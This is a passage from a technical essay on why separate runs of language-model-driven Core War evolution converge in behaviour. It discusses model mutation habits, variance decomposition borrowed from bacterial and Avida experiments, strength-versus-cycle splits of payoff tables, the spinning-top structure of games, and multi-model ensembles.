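A language model that keeps returning to certain programs could make runs similar even without selection. The 300-edit chains that Gurkan and colleagues ran without selection are good evidence that models do this. In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 skeletons, or program structures, and the median was about ten. The traditional random operator found far more skeletons from the same starting programs, so the small size of the programming language doesn't explain the model's narrow range.

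Most chains found nearly all their programs within the first 50 to 100 edits. After that, many alternated between two versions. Some stayed among a few similar programs for dozens of steps, jumped to a different group and got stuck again. Most of the repetition in skeletons came from edits that didn't change the structure.

Similar prompts could give very different results. When the model started from the smallest program, five prompts that asked for slight, small or minor changes each produced only four programs in 300 edits, while asking for "minor but meaningful modifications" produced 41. The Core War prompt asks for changes that could improve performance, so the closest wording is probably "small improvements". Chains with that wording visited 54, 15 and 28 skeletons from the three starting programs. These are single chains, but they suggest that the habit may have been milder in Core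 War than the median of ten implies.

Gurkan and colleagues found large differences between the seven models they tested, and these were mostly the same across four prompts. Both models that they tested with and without reasoning explored more with it. However, they ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt. When a model wrote an invalid program, it had to try again, and sometimes a different model took over, which may have affected the amount of variety. They also never ran the programs, so they don't know how much the programs' behaviour varied.

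Repetition within a line of descent could keep separate runs apart instead of bringing them together. Two chains that used the prompt for "a small mutation" suggest how. The chain from the medium-sized program visited 33 programs with one skeleton, and the chain from the large program visited 224 programs with three skeletons. The simplest explanation is that each chain kept the structure it started with, and the larger structure had more places for substitutions.

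Other experiments have found that separate runs of a model produce similar results. Gurkan and colleagues describe a study by Hintze and colleagues in which AI systems repeatedly turned text into images and back into text. Across 700 runs, the images converged on 12 visual themes. Gurkan and colleagues also cite work on LLaMEA, a system that evolves optimisation programs, whose runs tended to cluster around structurally similar solutions. But LLaMEA uses selection, so that result doesn't show how much of the clustering came from the model.

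In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. They did this three times with each of five models. The vocabulary kept growing, but text embeddings showed that runs of the same model stayed close in meaning. Mixing model families in a conversation didn't reliably increase the variety.

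Their results also show that runs can become more alike even as their wording becomes more varied. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36 times, while the average distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. Only one intervention, training that rewarded diverse output, significantly increased the distance between runs, and it did so because each run broke down into its own repetitive nonsense. Kong and colleagues studied conversations without a goal, which differ greatly from programs under selection, so their results show only that a model can make separate runs more similar, not that this happened in Core War.

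### What the flat code curve rules out

The variance of the warriors' code stayed about the same as the edits accumulated. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the programs become alike because the model writes the same few templates everywhere. If that were happening, the variance should have fallen.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because the embedding may respond to names and comments, which can vary endlessly while the instructions repeat. A first-round champion is also the product of many edits and may have little human code left. If the model's coding patterns already dominated by then, the curve would be flat from round 1.

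One version of this explanation can't be tested with the code curve. When asked to improve a warrior, the model may keep adding the same kinds of ingredient, such as more SPL instructions, to programs that otherwise remain different. Even without pressure from opponents, the programs' results would then grow more alike while their code stayed far apart, which is the pattern in Core War.

The best control is to repeat the 300-edit experiment in Redcode. The model would make a chain of edits from each of the 96 starting warriors, using the Core War prompt and no selection. The edited warriors would then fight the 317 test opponents, and the researchers would calculate V along the chains. The chains should be as long as the champions' lines of descent, which are probably much shorter than the number of iterations because the search picks parents from all over the grid.

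Without safeguards, a collection of broken warriors that lose to almost everyone would look almost perfectly converged in this test. Warriors that the model writes without any search beat only 1.7% of opponents, so p(1 − p) is 0.017. The researchers could avoid much of this problem by rejecting any edit that leaves a warrior unable to survive alone in the core, and by reporting V as a share of the total variance.

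Another control would replace the language model with random changes to instructions and numbers. If behaviour still converged, that convergence could not be due to a language model. But Kumar and colleagues note that most earlier attempts to evolve warriors without a language model worked only in small cores. A fair comparison might have to run both methods in a small core, and the model's runs would first have to converge there as they did in the full-sized game.

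### Adaptation, chance and history

The antibiotic experiment described earlier follows a design that biologists have used since the 1990s. As Bundy and colleagues recount, Travisano and colleagues (1995) let 12 *E. coli* populations evolve from the same ancestor for 2,000 generations on glucose. They then took three clones from each population and let all 36 evolve for another 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. This let them separate the effects of adaptation (the change in the overall average), chance (differences within groups that share an ancestor) and history (differences between those groups).

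Evolution on maltose largely erased the differences in fitness that had built up on glucose. Chance and history mattered more for cell size, which selection did not act on directly. Wagenaar and Adami applied the same design to digital organisms in 2004.

Bundy and colleagues also varied the length of the history. They took founders from their ten Avida populations after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates, the system's unit of time. Each of the 30 founders started ten new populations in each of two new environments, which made 600 populations in all. One environment rewarded the same 38 logic functions as the old environment, plus 38 new ones. The other rewarded only the new functions. The populations then evolved for 100,000 updates.

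For the founders with the longest past, history mattered as much as adaptation where the old functions still earned rewards, but adaptation outweighed even the longest history where they didn't. This difference was consistent across all ten original populations (p = 0.002). So how quickly populations lose the influence of their past depends on how much of it is still useful. The disappearance of old differences therefore doesn't show that the new environment has a single best solution.

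Unlike fitness, genome length was under weak selection, and the differences between founders largely persisted. This resembles the Core War result, in which code stayed varied while behaviour converged. Selection acts on a warrior's battle scores, and many different programs can earn the same score. We would therefore expect varied code under several of these explanations, so it doesn't specifically support a shared strategy.

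Santos-Lopez and colleagues explain how to interpret changes in an average and a variance together. For populations descended from a single ancestor, a higher average with no more variance points to selection, while more variance around the same average points to chance. When the ancestors differ, evolution may also erase the initial variation. A rise in generality with a fall in variance between different starting warriors fits this last pattern, which doesn't require a shared strategy.

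### A plan of runs

Researchers can combine this design with the controls above by training each starting warrior under every condition. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* describes an experiment of this kind in *E. coli*. It used four natural strains, each in its original form and with each of three mutations added separately. These 16 types evolved in four environments, with three populations per type in each environment, for a total of 192. Because every type evolved in every environment, the experiment could also show whether the effect of a starting point depended on the environment.

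For Core War, 16 starting warriors with six runs each would make 96 runs, the number Kumar and colleagues used at each history length. Five sets of 96 would cover the main explanations:

| Set | Opponents | What the set tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Each run's own champions | Whether the original result reappears |
| Separate pools | Ten human warriors, a different ten for each starting warrior | Whether runs converge when their opponents don't grow alike |
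| Common pool | The same ten human warriors for every run | Whether shared opponents are enough |
| No selection | None, and every edit that leaves a working program is kept | Whether the model's habits are enough |
| Second model | Each run's own champions, with a different model making the edits | Whether both models' runs approach the same behaviour |

The separate pools of ten would use 160 human warriors in total, including the 16 starting ones, and any one of those pools could serve as the common pool. That leaves 157 of the 317 warriors for testing, and all five sets should face all of them. Every run should have the same number of iterations, except those without selection, whose chains should match the champions' lines of descent.

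Comparing runs from the second model with those from the first is the most direct test of whether the game produces the attractor. If each model's runs converged but the two groups approached different average scores against the test opponents, the attractor would depend on the model, and Core War would have no single attractor of its own. If both groups approached the same scores, the game would be the more likely source, unless the models were so similar that they shared the same tendencies.

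Within each set, the researchers would split the variance in every round. For each test opponent, let W be the variance among the six runs from one starting warrior, averaged over the 16 warriors. Let B be the variance of the 16 averages. Both are sample variances, which divide by one less than the number of values. Then

```
chance  = W
history = B - W/6
```

The subtraction is needed because an average of six runs still contains a sixth of the chance variance. Averaging the results over the test opponents gives one pair of numbers per round.

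Here is how a fall in total variance could mislead, with invented numbers:

| | W | B | Chance | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Round 20 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Total variance falls by nearly half entirely because the influence of the starting warrior has faded. Two runs from the same starting warrior differ as much in round 20 as they did in round 5, even though a plot of the total would look like strong convergence.

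An attractor would also have to reduce the variance due to chance. The six runs from one warrior begin with the same program, so the variance among them must rise at first. If they are all converging on the same behaviour, this variance should later fall in the ordinary runs but not in the chains without selection. It should also fall as a share of the total variance, since ties or high win rates could otherwise explain the drop.

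The plan, with six runs from each of 16 starting warriors, measures the effect of chance more precisely than the effect of history. For a single normally distributed score, the standard error is about 16% for the variance among runs with the same start, which has 80 degrees of freedom, and about 37% for the variance among the 16 averages. More starting warriors with fewer runs each would measure history better, but only the variance among runs with the same start can distinguish an attractor from fading memory.

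## One generalist or a set of specialists

Separate runs can converge on a single winning strategy only if the game has one. A game in which the more skilled player always wins has one, but rock-paper-scissors doesn't, because every move loses to another. Most games lie between these extremes, and a table of results can show roughly where.

### Splitting a payoff table

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* proves that every symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is the sum of two parts, one due to strength and one due to cycles:

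```
result of i against j = (s_i - s_j) + c_ij
```

Here a result above zero is a win. The strength s_i is strategy i's average result against every strategy in the table, including itself. The cyclic part c_ij is what remains of i's result against j after subtracting the difference in their strengths, and it averages zero for each strategy.

The two versions of AlphaGo and the program Zen that Balduzzi and colleagues compared make a good example, because they beat one another in a ring. Subtracting 0.5 from each win rate gives this table:

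| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Zen | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.033 |
| Version 2 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.100 |
| Zen | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.133 |

Each pairing then splits as follows:

| Pairing | Result | Due to strength | Due to the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 against version 2 | +0.200 | −0.067 | +0.267 |
| Version 2 against Zen | +0.500 | +0.233 | +0.267 |
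| Zen against version 1 | +0.100 | −0.167 | +0.267 |

Version 2 is the strongest on average, but it loses to version 1 because its lead in strength over version 1 (0.067) is smaller than its disadvantage in the cycle (0.267). To beat every opponent, it would need that lead to be about four times as large.

"Generalist" can mean two things. In the weak sense, it is the strategy with the highest average result, and any finite table has one. In the strong sense, it is a strategy that beats every other one, which exists only if its lead in strength over each opponent outweighs any cyclic disadvantage. Kumar and colleagues' measure of generality can detect a weak generalist, but it can detect a strong one only if it reaches 100%.

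No other split of the same table has these properties. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the idea to the preferences used in training language models, gives a short proof. If a second set of strengths also left a remainder that averaged zero for each strategy, then averaging each strategy's results would give the first set again, apart from a constant. That constant cancels when we subtract one strength from another.

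But these strengths depend on which strategies are in the table. Adding a second copy of Zen lowers version 1's strength from 0.033 to 0 and doubles version 2's to 0.2. Leaving strategies out can mislead even more. If a table contains only rock and paper, paper looks simply stronger and there is no cyclic part, but adding scissors makes all three strengths zero. Likewise, a champion that looks dominant among 317 human-written warriors may belong to a cycle with programs nobody has written yet.

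A cyclic part doesn't always mean there is a cycle, either. Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and A beats C in 98.8%, as Elo ratings would predict. The split gives a cyclic part of 0.104 per pairing, although A ranks above B and B above C. This happens because win rates can't exceed 100%, so A's advantage over C can't be twice its advantage over B. Balduzzi and colleagues avoid this by splitting the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the win rate. Their method doesn't work when one side wins every game, as version 2 did against Zen, because the odds are then infinite.

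### Similar strategies form fewer cycles

The amount of cycling in a table also depends on how alike the strategies are. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) shows that similar competitors approach a strict ranking if small changes in a strategy cause only small, smooth changes in its results.

The "disc game" from *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* shows why. A strategy is a point on a disc, and the result of (a, b) against (c, d) is ad − bc. The game as a whole is purely cyclic, and three points spaced evenly around the centre play rock-paper-scissors. But three neighbouring points, P = (1, 0), Q = (0.9, 0.05) and R = (1, 0.1), form a clean ranking. P beats Q by 0.05, Q beats R by 0.04, and P beats R by 0.1, with a cyclic part of only about 0.003 per pairing. If the points were ten times closer together, the differences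 in strength would shrink about tenfold and the cyclic part about a hundredfold.

This suggests another possible reason for the 77% fall in three-way cycles that Kumar and colleagues found with a longer history. A long history makes champions change more slowly, so the champions of one run should be more alike. Similar programs may form fewer cycles even if none of them has become more general. It's unclear how far this applies to Core War, where small changes to a program often have large effects on its results. For example, changing a single number in Dwarf makes it bomb itself.

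### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the strategies in games people play generally form the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for strength, and width for the variety of strategies that are about equally strong but beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. In the middle there are many styles of play, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. The variety shrinks again near the top because the strongest players have fewer weaknesses to exploit.

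There is a partial proof that the middle is wide. In a long game, players can use their early moves to signal a number to each other while both a win and a loss remain possible. We can then write strategies that each signal their own number, read the opponent's, look up the pair in an agreed table, and win or lose on purpose accordingly. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including a huge cycle in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. This works with 47 strategies for tic-tac-toe, and for Go it gives a cycle at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies long. But a search that rewards winning is unlikely to produce strategies that lose on purpose, so the proof is little guide to the variety that runs would meet in practice. It also doesn't show that the top is narrow.

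For that, Czarnecki and colleagues rely on experiments. They sort strategies into layers with a method they call Nash clustering:

1. Find the Nash equilibrium of the whole table. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
2. Put every strategy with a positive weight into the first layer and remove it from the table.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until none are left.

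Suppose a table contains weak and strong versions of rock, paper and scissors, plus one champion. Each strong version beats all the weak ones, and the champion beats all six. The layers, from the top, then have 1, 3 and 3 members. If we remove the champion, the three strong versions form the top layer and there is no single generalist.

The researchers built tables for nine games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, Go on a 3×3 board and StarCraft II. For most of these games, they created about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, including some that tried to lose. In all nine games, the layers were largest at medium strength and smaller toward both ends. The top layer in 3×3 Go still contained several strategies, which the researchers attribute to symmetries in the rules.

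The way the players were made may exaggerate the narrowing. The strongest players were mostly the same algorithms searching further ahead, and in a tiny game deep searches tend to find the same best moves. A strong player built on different principles might have made the top layer wider.

KataGo's weakness suggests that this can happen in full-sized Go. Nash clustering would put KataGo, a professional and the ring attacker in the top layer because they form a cycle, even though the attacker is weak against everyone else. If the table had left out the attacker, KataGo would have been alone at the top.

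### What the top predicts for convergence

The layers show more precisely what a pool of past opponents needs to contain. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if the pool includes every member of one layer, any new strategy that beats them all must belong to a higher layer. A strategy from the same layer or a lower one would have been available when that layer's equilibrium was computed, and it would have broken the equilibrium by beating every member. The guarantee doesn't hold if the pool covers only some of the layer's styles.

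Each experiment started with the weakest players in a table and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the current group on average. To make the test hard, the replacement was always the weakest player that met this condition. Small groups cycled between strategies, but groups that were large enough reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. If there is less variety among the strongest strategies, fewer opponents are needed at that level, so a history of ten champions could be too short early in a run and long enough later.

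If Core War has this shape, champions from separate runs should become more alike as they approach the top, so generality would rise while variance between runs fell. Kumar and colleagues found this pattern. But runs that start near the bottom should first spread out as they climb toward the wide middle. Nobody knows how high the 96 runs began, but the single-round specialists did worse than a typical human warrior, so an early rise in variance would not have been surprising.

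The account also predicts that variance depends on strength, regardless of the round or the history length. Researchers could check this by using the existing battle results to plot variance against average generality for K = 1 and K = 10. The spinning top would fit if both sets of runs followed the same curve. If runs with a longer history were more alike at the same level of generality, averaging over a larger pool of opponents would be a better explanation.

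Variance needn't reach zero even among perfect players. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always tie with each other, but one may set traps that catch more beginners and so score higher against a fixed set of weaker opponents. Core War's test collection probably contains many weak programs, so champions could be equally hard to beat and still score differently against it.

In some games, the layers don't narrow toward the top. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide the same number of coins among several areas, and whoever puts more coins into an area wins it. With ten coins and three areas, the split (4, 3, 3) beats (2, 6, 2), which beats (0, 5, 5), which beats (4, 3, 3). Anyone who knows the opponent's split can beat it by outbidding it in the two areas with the fewest coins. Czarnecki and colleagues found that Blotto's layers kept growing toward the top, because playing well means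 mixing more and more splits. In the disc game, no group size prevented cycling.

In Core War, as in Blotto, players commit to a strategy before they see the opponent's. Unlike a Blotto player, a warrior can then scan the core and react to what it finds. Czarnecki and colleagues didn't test Core War, but a test would be fairly easy. It would mean running all 317 human warriors against each other and applying Nash clustering to the results. At 20 battles per pairing, that is about a million battles, compared with 12 million to measure the generality of 1,920 champions. Adding the evolved champions to the table would show how high they rank.

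### Bacteria and viruses that stop broadening

*Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its virus, which escalate in nutrient-rich liquid, can also move from evolving generalists to fluctuating selection within a single experiment. At first, the bacteria evolve to resist more kinds of virus, and the viruses evolve to infect more kinds of bacteria. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes experiments by Hall and colleagues in which resistance and infectivity later levelled off at intermediate values and fluctuating selection began. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a later review, also finds escalation in short experiments and fluctuating selection in long ones.

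Some populations contained bacteria that resisted every virus in the tests, or viruses that infected every bacterium, so they hadn't simply run out of useful mutations. Hall and colleagues suggest that breadth reduces fitness more and more. Suppose a bacterium that resists all viruses grows at 70% of the normal rate, while one that resists only the most common virus grows at 95% but dies if it meets another kind. When the most common virus accounts for 80% of encounters, the specialist does better, at 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. When that share falls to 70%, the specialist's figure drops to 0.665 and the generalist does better. Which type wins therefore depends on the current mix of opponents.

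*Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* distinguishes two forms of fluctuation. In one, broad and narrow types alternate in being common. In the other, one set of specialists replaces another, so the targets change but breadth stays about the same. The researchers tested 120 viruses against 120 bacteria from each of 12 populations, or 14,400 tests per population. They warn that a single community can show escalation and both kinds of fluctuation at once. In Core War, escalation would raise generality, fluctuating breadth would make it rise and fall, and changing specialists would leave it level while the pattern of wins kept changing.

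*The Zoetrope effect in phage evolution* reports that laboratory contests between bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, often end in victory for the bacteria, which can lose or alter the molecule the virus attaches to. The virus can respond only by changing how it binds, and in one case the estimated wait for a suitable mutation was more than seven years. These one-sided outcomes closely resemble disengagement in artificial co-evolution.

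Generality has drawbacks in Core War too. A warrior has room for only 100 instructions, and a turn used for scanning can't be used to copy itself or drop a bomb. Twenty rounds may be too few to show whether these limits eventually stop generality from rising.

### When specialists are more useful

Convergence on a good generalist is useful to someone who can enter only one program and doesn't know the opponent. It is less useful to someone who can choose a program after learning the opponent. It can also be a liability if many people rely on copies of the same strategy, because an attack that beats one copy will also beat the others.

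A study by Chong and colleagues of diversity in the prisoner's dilemma shows how much being able to choose among strategies can matter. They evolved populations of 30 strategies for 600 generations in the version of the game with four levels of cooperation, running each method 30 times. They then measured the share of test opponents that the best single strategy beat, counting ties as losses, and the share that at least one of the top five beat. One test used 100,000 random opponents and the other used 20 strong ones.

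The baseline had no special means of keeping the population varied. The other methods worked as follows:

- Competitive sharing gives more credit for beating opponents that few others beat.
- Implicit sharing gives credit only to whichever strategy in a small group does best against a given opponent.
- The Pareto method ranks one strategy below another only if the other does at least as well against everyone and better against someone.
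- Reduced virulence is Cartlidge and Bullock's rule of not giving the highest fitness to the most frequent winners.
- High mutation changes each entry in a strategy with a probability of 25% instead of 5%.

| Method | Best single, random opponents | Any of five, random opponents | Best single, strong opponents | Any of five, strong opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.6% | 73.7% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
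| Competitive sharing | 90.0% | 95.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| Implicit sharing | 55.3% | 91.7% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Pareto | 69.4% | 91.6% | 36.0% | 63.8% |
| Reduced virulence | 44.9% | 68.2% | 12.8% | 26.3% |
| High mutation | 46.8% | 81.9% | 17.7% | 49.0% |

Implicit sharing and high mutation made the populations much more varied, but their best single strategies did no better than the baseline's. Their sets of five strategies did much better than the baseline's against random opponents, but the gains against strong opponents were small and could have been due to chance. Reduced virulence gave the worst results.

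The figures for sets assume that someone always picks the right strategy for each opponent, so they are upper limits. Chong and colleagues didn't build such a selector, but their averages show roughly how good one would have to be. With implicit sharing, the top five strategies beat 53.6% of random opponents on average. Suppose a selector makes the best choice in a share q of games and picks at random in the rest. The set's win rate is then

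```
53.6 + q × (91.7 - 53.6)
```

It passes the baseline's best single strategy when q is above 21%, and the best single strategy from competitive sharing when q reaches about 96%. So a set of specialists can easily beat a mediocre generalist, but needs a nearly perfect selector to beat a good one.

In this version of the test, always defecting is known to be the best strategy, with the highest possible win rate against any mix of opponents. Competitive sharing did well because it produced populations that defected nearly all the time. Their behaviour was no more varied than the baseline's, but their genotypes varied more. Two strategies in the same population differed in 31% of their entries on average, compared with 18% for the baseline. Many of those differences were in replies to situations that never came up.

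This is a small-scale version of the pattern in Core War, where behaviour is similar but code varies, and here the strategies really do share one generalist. It also suggests that the warriors' code could stay varied because some of the differences may be in lines that never run, which a record of the executed instructions would reveal. The value of convergence depends heavily on whether the score counts games won or payoff earned, since always defecting wins the most games but earns little when two defectors meet.

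### Four language models in Core War

If a single model tends to write a narrow range of programs, using several models might widen the range and also produce better generalists. Donaghy and Rastogi tested this by running the Digital Red Queen code with GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared three set-ups:

- Solo: one search with one model, making 250 model calls per round.
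- One-model ensemble: four searches with the same model, making 62 calls each.
- Mixed ensemble: four searches with a different model each, also making 62 calls each.

At the end of a round, each search in an ensemble sent its champion to the others. The champion joined their opponents and could also fill an empty cell in their MAP-Elites grids. The table gives the highest generality each model's champions reached, as the share of held-out human warriors they beat or tied:

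| Model | Mixed ensemble | One-model ensemble | Solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 76.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 53.8% | 65.0% |

The mixed ensemble came first for all four models. Ensembles of a single model beat solo runs for Sonnet and GPT-5.2 but did worse for GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku, so splitting the same budget among four searches doesn't reliably help by itself.

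These differences rest on very little data. Donaghy and Rastogi don't state how many runs they did, but every average and standard deviation in their table could come from one to four runs, each scoring a multiple of 5%. That suggests a test set of about 20 warriors. If so, Sonnet's lead of 2.5 points over its one-model ensemble amounts to half an opponent, and Haiku's lead of 16 points to about three. They also report peak generality, which somewhat inflates every figure because the best round is chosen by its test score.

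A simpler explanation than diversity for the weaker models' gains is access to a better model. In a mixed ensemble, Haiku can receive a champion that Sonnet wrote, edit it slightly and produce a strong champion of its own. The four searches in the mixed ensemble averaged 77.1%, while the four that all used Sonnet averaged 82.5%, so Sonnet alone was the better choice for producing four good champions.

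The evidence that mixing models widens the range of programs is stronger. Donaghy and Rastogi merged the grids from each ensemble's four searches, kept the best program in each cell, and compared the result with a solo grid. The QD-score is the sum of the scores in all filled cells.

| Set-up | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| One-model ensemble | 59.0% | 29.85 |
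| Mixed ensemble | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Different models apparently write different kinds of program, which would explain the mixed ensemble's wider coverage. Merging four grids doesn't explain it, because the one-model ensemble also merged four and filled slightly fewer cells than the solo runs. The QD-scores are harder to compare because the programs faced different opponents.

The paper is also inconsistent about which set-up had the highest QD-score. According to the caption of the plot of QD-score over the rounds, the one-model ensemble leads through the final round, but in the table and the main text the mixed ensemble is well ahead. The caption may be left over from an earlier draft, but we can't tell which is right without the underlying data. The coverage results don't have this inconsistency.

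A set-up can fill more cells without producing better specialists, since a cell can hold a program that beats almost no opponents. To find out whether the extra variety is useful, researchers could play every program in each merged grid against a large set of held-out warriors and count how many of those warriors lose to at least one program. They would need to compare equal numbers of programs from each set-up, because a larger set has more chances to include a winner.
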